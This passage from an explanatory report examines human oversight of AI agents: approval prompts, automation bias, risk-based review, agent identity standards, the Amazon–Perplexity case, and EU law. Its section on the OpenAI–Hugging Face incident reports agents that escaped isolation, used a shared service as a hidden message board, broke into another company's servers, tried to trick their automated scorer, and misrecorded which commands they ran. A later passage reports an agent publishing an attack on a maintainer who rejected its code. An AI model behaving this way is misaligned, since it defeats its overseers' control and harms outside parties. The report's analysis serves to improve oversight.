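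Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

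Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as users gained experience, they more often let Claude Code run without manual approval. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced some manual approval with monitoring. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but the interruption rate does not measure how much harm they prevented, because an interruption may only mean that the user changed their mind about the design.

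Other users removed the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

The company responded by removing people from most approvals. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Fixed rules allow actions that only read information. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later. The classifier checks everything else. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty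 in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right, and others none. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

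*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It found this bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People were most likely to stop checking the automation when other work competed for their attention.

An approval prompt creates similar conditions. The user is in the middle of another job, the agent is usually right, and accepting is the quickest way back to work. A better agent makes this worse in one respect, because a user who sees an error once a month has less reason to keep checking than one who sees an error every hour. Total harm may still fall because there are fewer errors to miss, but the deployer cannot assume that the user will catch those that remain.

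### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions, and argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. If so, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safer. When an algorithm causes harm, they also let the agency and the vendor blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

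The furniture maker could end up in the same position if its bookkeeping-software company advertises that "a human approves every payment" and the owner therefore accepts a weaker payment check than they otherwise would. If the bookkeeper is tired and approves a forged bill, the software company can say that its product worked as designed.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

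A weak reviewer may still be better than none, unless having one persuades a company to take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Green fears. A company that drops the approval step because people are bad at it might put nothing in its place, and then even the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that reviewers caught would get through.

Review tasks differ in whether the reviewer can look up the right answer. A bookkeeper checking a payment can look up the order, but an official who sees a score predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has no such record. Evidence that people struggle to correct predictions about other people therefore doesn't show that they can't compare two account numbers when they have the time and the records.

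Oversight also gives people affected by an agent someone to complain to, which is one reason legislators keep requiring it, as in the EU's AI Act. But a person can hear complaints without approving each of the agent's actions.

Green's demand for evidence still stands after all these replies, and companies can meet it. Anthropic's test with planted commands is the kind that Green wanted agencies to pass before relying on human review. A deployer could run a small version by adding a few fake payments that should be refused to the bookkeeper's queue each month, with the bank connection off, and counting how many the bookkeeper refuses.

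### How much can one person approve?

Even a reviewer who never got tired would run out of time. Suppose an agent takes 400 consequential actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

If twenty agents together take 8,000 actions a day, reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take about 67 hours a day. That is more than eight people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. One person trying to approve every action in an eight-hour day would have 3.6 seconds for each.

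The thirty-second figure is also a guess, and it suits only simple actions. A reviewer can compare an account number with the supplier file in that time, but would need far longer to read 200 lines of code.

Approval can also cancel out the time an agent saves. The invoice agent takes about five actions for each of 40 invoices a day. If the bookkeeper spent 30 seconds approving every action, each invoice would take two and a half minutes, which is probably long enough to pay a routine bill by hand. Approvals would take 1 hour 40 minutes a day, compared with 20 minutes if the bookkeeper approved only the 40 payments.

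### Sending only risky actions to a person

Under risk-based approval, software or a fixed policy sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. Low-risk actions go ahead, and a person decides on the rest. At a company whose twenty agents take 8,000 actions a day, a policy that referred 2 per cent of them would send 160 to a reviewer. One person could spend three minutes on each and finish in eight hours.

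A person cannot refuse an action that they never see, so everything depends on the sorting. The share of harmful actions that the system stops is

s × r

where s is the share of harmful actions that the sorting refers to a person, and r is the share of those that the person refuses. If the sorting refers 83 per cent and the reviewer refuses half of them, the system stops about 42 per cent. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 83 per cent and no further.

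The 83 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's own tests of its classifier, although that classifier blocks actions itself instead of referring them to a person. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That sample is too small to estimate the miss rate precisely.

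In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user can often clarify what they meant in a few seconds, so a system might refer an action to them when it is unclear whether they authorised it, as well as when the action looks dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

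The furniture maker should also refer every change of bank details to a person, whatever the size of the bill. A change to a supplier's account number may look like routine data entry, but it determines where the next ten payments go.

The deployer can check the sorting by reviewing a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review, but this only reveals high error rates. If none of 300 sampled actions is harmful, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent (statisticians divide 3 by the sample size to get this limit). At that limit, the larger company's 7,840 unreviewed actions a day could still include about 78 harmful ones.

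### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Human oversight of AI agents failed for several weeks during an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolation through a shared internal service that they needed for their work, and they also used the service as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

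OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of warnings and responses:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
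| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed weaknesses, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and began containment |

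The on-call staff made their decision two weeks before the break-in, so lack of time was not the main problem. They had connected the alert to both the test and the message board, but they seem to have lacked an understanding of what the board meant and a rule that such a discovery should stop the test. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later saw that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Someone looking for a security flaw will fix it and continue, as OpenAI did in early July.

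Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents had set up a new message board by the next day. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out why the agents were looking for a way out. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

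Employees may also have warned executives before any of these dates. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. According to the employees, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the company added no security measures. If that account is right, the employees who saw the risk could not reduce it themselves and had to rely on executives who were working to a deadline.

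#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also developing software that would end a test when nobody answers, as well as rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

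The rule about pausing is probably the most important of these changes. Staff are now supposed to stop unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas in June they continued unless they saw a reason to stop. The rule's weakness will be false alarms, because each one now interrupts the work.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for. In June, its staff had two weeks' warning and let the test run, so an extra day would have helped only if the new rule had also made them act.

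Stopping everything took longer than noticing the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 parts of the shared service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the problem. But on 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down.

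#### What the outside reviewers concluded

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers found during six days at the company. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

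In about 7 per cent of the records that the researchers examined, agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, describes the examples as easily noticed tests and adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a person who monitors an agent through its own record needs that record to be accurate. The bookkeeper should therefore check payments in the bank's records, which the invoice agent cannot alter.

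The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards, investigation or planned remedies were adequate, so their work does not confirm that the new rules will succeed. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

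In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Staff made the decision of 27 June, so explaining it would also require interviewing them and reading their messages.

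### When people do prevent harm

People have stopped agents too, sometimes in the same incidents. Hugging Face found the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI got in touch. In the AI Security Institute's incident, a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's tests exist because an employee had said no to the agent.

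These examples do not show how often human oversight succeeds, because nobody knows how many similar actions people let through. They suggest why people sometimes perform much better than Anthropic's testers. The maintainer was judging an outside contribution, did not need it for any task, and could keep the code out by doing nothing. Hugging Face's staff were already suspicious because they were investigating an intruder. By contrast, a developer who has asked an agent to finish a job has a reason to approve its actions, because every refusal delays the work.

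The furniture maker can give its bookkeeper some of the maintainer's advantages. When a supplier's bank details change, the system can hold the payment until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier on the number already on file. The call takes a few minutes and uses information that neither the agent nor the email could have altered. If the bookkeeper is on holiday, the payment stays on hold.

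## Can outsiders recognise, trace and stop an agent?

Outsiders can reliably recognise an agent only if its builder chooses to identify it, and they usually have to rely on companies they have no contract with to stop it. The furniture maker and its software company chose the invoice agent's controls, but the furniture maker's suppliers had no say.

Suppose the timber supplier has a website where customers can see their bills and change their orders. One morning a program logs in with the furniture maker's password and asks for order 381 to go to a new address. The supplier would want to know:

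- whether it is dealing with an agent, which might repeat a mistake many times before anyone noticed;
- whose agent it is;
- whether the agent may change a delivery address or only read bills;
- whom to call if something looks wrong.

The furniture maker's password establishes almost none of this, because a visitor who has it could also be the bookkeeper or a thief.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

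The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. It dates from 1994, when most such visitors were crawlers collecting pages for search engines. The file cannot block a program that isn't built to read and obey it, and the internet standard for the format warns that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. Many builders also think that the file doesn't apply when a program visits a page because a user asked it to. Google, for instance, tells site owners that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt.

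Programs can also identify themselves by name. Every browser sends websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which normally gives its name and version. An agent could use this line to identify itself, and the supplier could then send the agent to a page meant for agents or turn it away. But any program can send any text, so an agent can send the same string as an ordinary copy of Chrome, and a fraudster's program can send the string of a well-known agent.

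If agents don't honestly declare themselves, the supplier has to guess which visitors are agents, using clues such as their internet addresses and how fast they click. The supplier will sometimes block human customers and admit agents.

### What a signed request proves

A cryptographic signature makes a declared name much harder to fake. RFC 9421, an internet standard published in 2024, describes how to sign a web request. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

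1. The bookkeeping-software company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent makes a request, the surrounding software selects the parts to protect, such as the destination and a digital fingerprint of the contents. It adds the time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs all of this with the private key, which the model never sees, and attaches the signature to the request.
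4. The supplier's website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a protected part, the check fails.

The standard lets the parties decide which parts of a request to sign and where to find the key. A convention called Web Bot Auth fills this gap by having the request name the website that holds the key. ChatGPT Agent, the only product in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests, does this.

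Suppose the supplier receives a validly signed request to change the delivery address:

| What the supplier wants to know | What the signature shows |
|---|---|
| Did the bookkeeping-software company's system send this? | Yes, unless someone has stolen the private key |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | No, as far as the signed parts are concerned |
| Is it a copy of an earlier request? | Only if the request includes a one-time number and the supplier keeps a list of those already used |
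| Did a language model choose this action? | Nothing, because a person or an ordinary program could use the same key |
| Which customer is the agent working for? | At most, the name that the software company put in the request |
| Did the furniture maker's owner want the address changed? | Nothing |
| Is the agent following instructions planted in an email? | Nothing, because a hijacked agent's requests get the same valid signature |

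With the signature, the supplier still knows which company to complain to and has evidence that the company would find hard to deny. The supplier can also block that company's agents without blocking everyone else's.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The software company's signature covers every agent it runs, perhaps for thousands of customers, so the supplier needs an identifier for a particular copy to report a problem with it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose such identifiers, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier would show others that they are dealing with an agent, and could link to information about its model, its builder and whoever is responsible for it.

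*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also led by Chan, proposes separate channels for agents' traffic. The supplier could then close the agents' channel in an emergency while human customers kept ordering. The paper also proposes a way to reverse an agent's actions. The supplier could provide this itself by letting customers cancel a change of address until the lorry leaves.

None of this shows that the owner gave the agent permission to change an order. For that, Tobin South and colleagues describe a set of linked credentials in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper. They extend OAuth 2.0 and a related standard, OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The owner of the furniture maker could use the scheme as follows:

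1. The owner logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token confirming who the owner is.
2. The agent has a token of its own, which identifies it and describes what it is.
3. The owner authorises a third token that links the other two and sets limits. It might allow this agent to read bills and confirm deliveries at the timber supplier until Friday.
4. The agent presents the tokens with its request. The supplier checks the signatures and the expiry date, and whether the owner has cancelled the delegation.
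5. The supplier compares the request with the limits. A change of address is not on the list, so it refuses.

This is far better than a shared password because the supplier's records show that an agent made the request and who authorised it, and the owner can cancel the agent's access without changing the bookkeeper's login.

The supplier still has to know that the person who signed was entitled to act for the furniture maker, because an employee who left last month might still have a valid personal identity. If the limits are too broad, the confused deputy problem remains. South and colleagues suggest turning people's plain-language instructions into precise permissions that someone can inspect.

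### What NIST has finished and what is still draft

Credentials like these are of little use unless the supplier's website can read them, so the parties need common standards. In the United States, NIST is coordinating much of this work. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative began in early 2026 under its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as supporting industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely across different systems.

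NIST has completed one round of consultation, on the security of agents. It asked for information in January, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments filed in March. NIST published its analysis of the responses in May as *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. This is some support for the view that agents are an ordinary security problem, though the analysis summarises opinions and NIST did not test any controls for it.

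Work on identity is less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is an initial public draft of a project proposal. According to NIST, its questions cover how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do, as well as non-repudiation, which means having evidence of an action that the responsible party cannot plausibly deny. Two industry coalitions replied that records should clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). The timber supplier would need such records in an argument over a misdirected delivery.

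NIST received over 600 formal responses to the identity paper and has released a summary of them. But *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still called the project to demonstrate these methods "planned". The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis.

The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks are not binding regulations, though they often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand of their suppliers. A bookkeeping-software company, for example, might adopt an identity standard because a bank insisted on it. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt told SiliconANGLE that standards alone would not prevent abuse, and that companies also need to attack their own agents to see how they behave.

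### Amazon's attempt to exclude Comet

Builders have a good reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block them. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Perplexity decided not to announce the agent in its user-agent string, although announcing it would have allowed Amazon to block it. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) treated this decision as central to the case.

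PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier to block Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing its agent's activity and argued that shops and agent builders cannot discuss problems unless agents are open about what they are.

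Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order and cancelled it on 4 August.

#### Why Amazon lost

The appeals court asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which for this law means entering them:

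1. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, and they send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's.
2. The law applies to "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. That covers people and companies, and the court considered the Assistant a tool.
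3. The user had therefore entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity had not.

The judges added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity to break in.

The decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the case continues. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company that exercised more control over its agent might still be liable. The court also left open claims based on contracts or civil wrongs, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

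In *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the law firm Cooley warns builders that an agent carries greater legal risk if it does not go through the user's computer. If the invoice agent ran on the software company's servers and contacted the timber supplier directly, the ruling might not protect that company. The company would be in a stronger position if the same agent ran in a browser on the bookkeeper's computer. This distinction makes sense under a law about entering computers, but it has very little to do with which agent is more dangerous to the supplier.

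Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against harmful agents and that the ruling weakened their power to set terms. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

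#### Blocking without a court order

Amazon can still block agents by technical means. It began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the day before it filed the new complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon recognised it well enough to show the notice. Such a block may stop working if the developer changes the agent, as Amazon says Perplexity did in 2025.

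Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know who is using its site. It told reporters that Muse appears to capture customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. A website cannot easily check from outside which is true. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

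But Amazon is not a neutral judge of other companies' shopping agents. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon is developing rival tools, including Buy For Me, which lets people buy other brands' goods inside Amazon's app. If a dominant shop can see which visitors are agents, it can admit its own, exclude competitors' and justify this as security. The appeals court thought that barring Comet would reduce consumer choice. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which describes a brief filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information from websites.

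Requiring agents to identify themselves and letting websites refuse them are separate policies. A regulator could require identification and still limit a dominant platform's grounds for refusing agents. Without such a limit, builders will keep the incentive Perplexity had to hide their agents.

### Privacy and evasion

Identification also reduces privacy for the people who use agents. A person can look around a shop without giving a name. If every request from their agent carried one, websites could record everything the agent looked at and combine their records. Chan and colleagues raise loss of privacy and concentration of power as problems with making agents more visible.

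The identity provider could reduce the loss by giving the owner a different pseudonym for each website. It would keep a list linking pseudonyms to real names and disclose an entry only under set conditions, such as a court order. The list would need protection because it would be valuable to thieves and governments. It would also make sense for websites to ask for less identification when less is at stake. The timber supplier needs to know who is redirecting a delivery, but not who is reading its price list.

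The harder problem is that a fraudster's agent can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person using a browser. The supplier could refuse all unsigned requests, but human customers don't sign theirs either, so it would have to make every customer prove that they are human or register in some other way. A fraudster could also set up a company, publish a public key and sign everything correctly. Something similar happened with HTTPS, which protects the connection to a website but does not show that the website is honest.

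Some agents may also invent identities without being told to, as one did in the AI Security Institute's incident. So identification is mainly useful against accidents, where the builder and the deployer want to know about the problem. It also helps a website decide which visitors to treat with more suspicion, though a missing signature will mean little until most honest agents have one.

### Who can switch an agent off?

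Several parties can stop all or part of the invoice agent. In the table, "model provider" means the company that runs the model, which is often the company that developed it.

| Who | What it can do | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Timber supplier | Block the login or the agent's signature | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Bank | Cancel the payment credential | Emails and changes to the supplier records |
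| Deployer | Halt the agent and cancel its credentials | Transfers already on their way, and work passed to other agents |
| Agent builder | Close the customer's account | Any copy on the customer's own machines |
| Model provider | Refuse further requests to the model | The agent, if its software can switch to another model |
| Cloud host, which rents out the computer | Shut the computer down | Copies running elsewhere |

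The deployer usually has the widest control over an agent, but an outsider has to find the deployer first. A visitor's internet address often leads to a cloud host, and a signature leads to the builder. Either company may know who its customer is and could pass on a complaint. An ordinary web request doesn't reveal which company is running the model. The model provider may see the tool calls its model proposes without learning that a supplier has complained about one of them.

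Even when the complaint reaches the right company, someone there has to decide whether to believe it. A rival could report a well-behaved agent to get it shut down, so providers should not stop an agent immediately on any stranger's word. If a complaint came with a signed copy of the disputed request, the provider could briefly pause the agent while it checked the complaint, but it would need someone on duty to do this. A complete shutdown is hard even for a company that controls both the models and the agents, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in.

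The supplier can act much faster on its own system. It can reject the change of address and suspend the login within seconds, without knowing who is responsible. That protects order 381, but the agent may be making the same mistake at ten other suppliers.

### OpenClaw and agents that nobody else can stop

The table applies when a builder, a model provider and a cloud host are all still involved. A deployer can do without all of them by running open-source agent software and an open-weight model on its own computer.

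OpenClaw is an AI agent that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released in late 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands and control a browser. It can also start itself at intervals to check for tasks. Anyone may copy and change the code, so Steinberger cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

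A user can connect OpenClaw to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which can then close the user's account. If the user instead runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no such account to close and no rented machine for a cloud host to shut down. The user can also remove any spending limits or stop controls that came with the software, and outside companies may not know that the agent exists.

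Such an agent still needs an internet connection to do much harm, and usually an email account or a way to pay. The companies that supply these can cut it off, and a court can order the seizure of the computer it runs on, if investigators can find it. Chan and colleagues suggest that, when deployment is decentralised, suppliers of computing power and online tools should require identification as a condition of service. This would work better for rented computers than for one that somebody already owns. An agent with several email accounts could also keep operating after losing one.

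There are legitimate reasons to run an agent on private hardware. A doctor's surgery might keep an agent on its own machine so that patients' records never leave the building, and the furniture maker could do the same with its accounts. An outside off-switch on every computer would take away much of that independence, and criminals could try to take control of the switch.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he had no reliable way to find out whose computer it was running on. The project could refuse the agent's code and GitHub could suspend its account, but neither could switch it off. The person who had set it up later contacted him without giving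 a name.

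## What does the law require before and after an agent is deployed?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires an ordinary office agent to be approved before it goes on sale, and neither has a general law requiring anyone to test the whole agent. Developers of very powerful models have some duties to assess them and to report serious failures. If an agent causes damage, courts decide who pays, mostly under rules older than language models.

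If a builder released the invoice agent in December 2026, the position would be roughly this:

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone approve it? | No | No, though the federal government has held back some of the strongest models |
| Must anyone test it? | The developer has to evaluate the model if it is among the most powerful. Duties for high-risk agents start in December 2027 | No general duty. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess their models |
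| Must anyone report its failures? | The developer, for serious incidents with the most powerful models; the firm responsible for personal data, for many leaks | The developer, for a narrow class of grave incidents under state law; the firm holding the data, for many leaks |
| Must anyone pay for its damage? | Whoever was at fault or broke a contract; the manufacturer, for some harm to individuals | Whoever was at fault or broke a contract; courts disagree on whether software is a product |

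The law therefore mainly covers the model and the damage. It leaves most guardrails in between, such as limits on the bank credential and the check on each payment, to companies and their contracts.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents, so they are not a separate category. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on a rented model, the model's developer has duties for the model and the agent's builder has separate duties for the finished system.

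The extent of the builder's duties depends on what the agent does and whose rights it affects. Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of agent to the rules that apply to them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. One that reads invoices, compares them with orders and triggers payments falls mainly under data protection law, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness.

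The furniture maker could cross that line by accident. Suppose the owner asks the invoice agent to decide which private customers may pay in instalments. This changes the agent's purpose, even though the software stays the same. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of its builder.

General office assistants are harder to classify because their builders sell them for almost any task. The Commission's draft guidelines contain more than 130 pages of examples. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads the guidelines as a sign that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly, and warns that the rules may cover products whose builders do not clearly rule out high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that regulators would assess linked agents as a single system if their combined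 actions serve a high-risk purpose, so builders cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents.

The high-risk rules would require many of the guardrails described so far, including risk management, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues argue that a builder has to enforce limits on an agent's permissions from outside the model. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise builders to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. Such a list would be useful to the furniture maker even if the law didn't require it.

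But these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for systems that deal with people or generate content; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
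| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into other products |

The delay gives standards bodies time to write the detailed requirements (Data Protection Report, 2026), and a company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply. This is a sensible reason for delay, since "human oversight" means little until someone specifies what the human must be able to see and stop. But high-risk agents will be on sale for at least another year without these duties. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

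#### The Commission's powers

Rules for the most powerful models are further along. A developer has extra duties if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. This category covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and others that the Commission designates, partly based on their autonomy and use of tools. The developer must manage the model's risks, including those that arise when builders use it in agents.

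Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The office's first step, in August, was only to send questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The office has a small staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees were working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe.

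The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found these insufficient. One of the AI Office's questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

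#### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover the break-ins, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to answer that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption is meant to let a developer test a dangerous model in isolation without first meeting every rule for a finished product, which is reasonable. That reasoning is much weaker once the test reaches someone else's computers, because the owner, in this case Hugging Face, never agreed to take part. The Commission would also have an easier case if the developer was already selling the model it tested, since the duty to manage that model's risks would apply anyway. If the lawyers are right, the Act will protect outsiders least during tests in which developers deliberately switch safeguards off.

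None of this affects the furniture maker, whose agent is an ordinary commercial product.

### The United States: voluntary review and export controls

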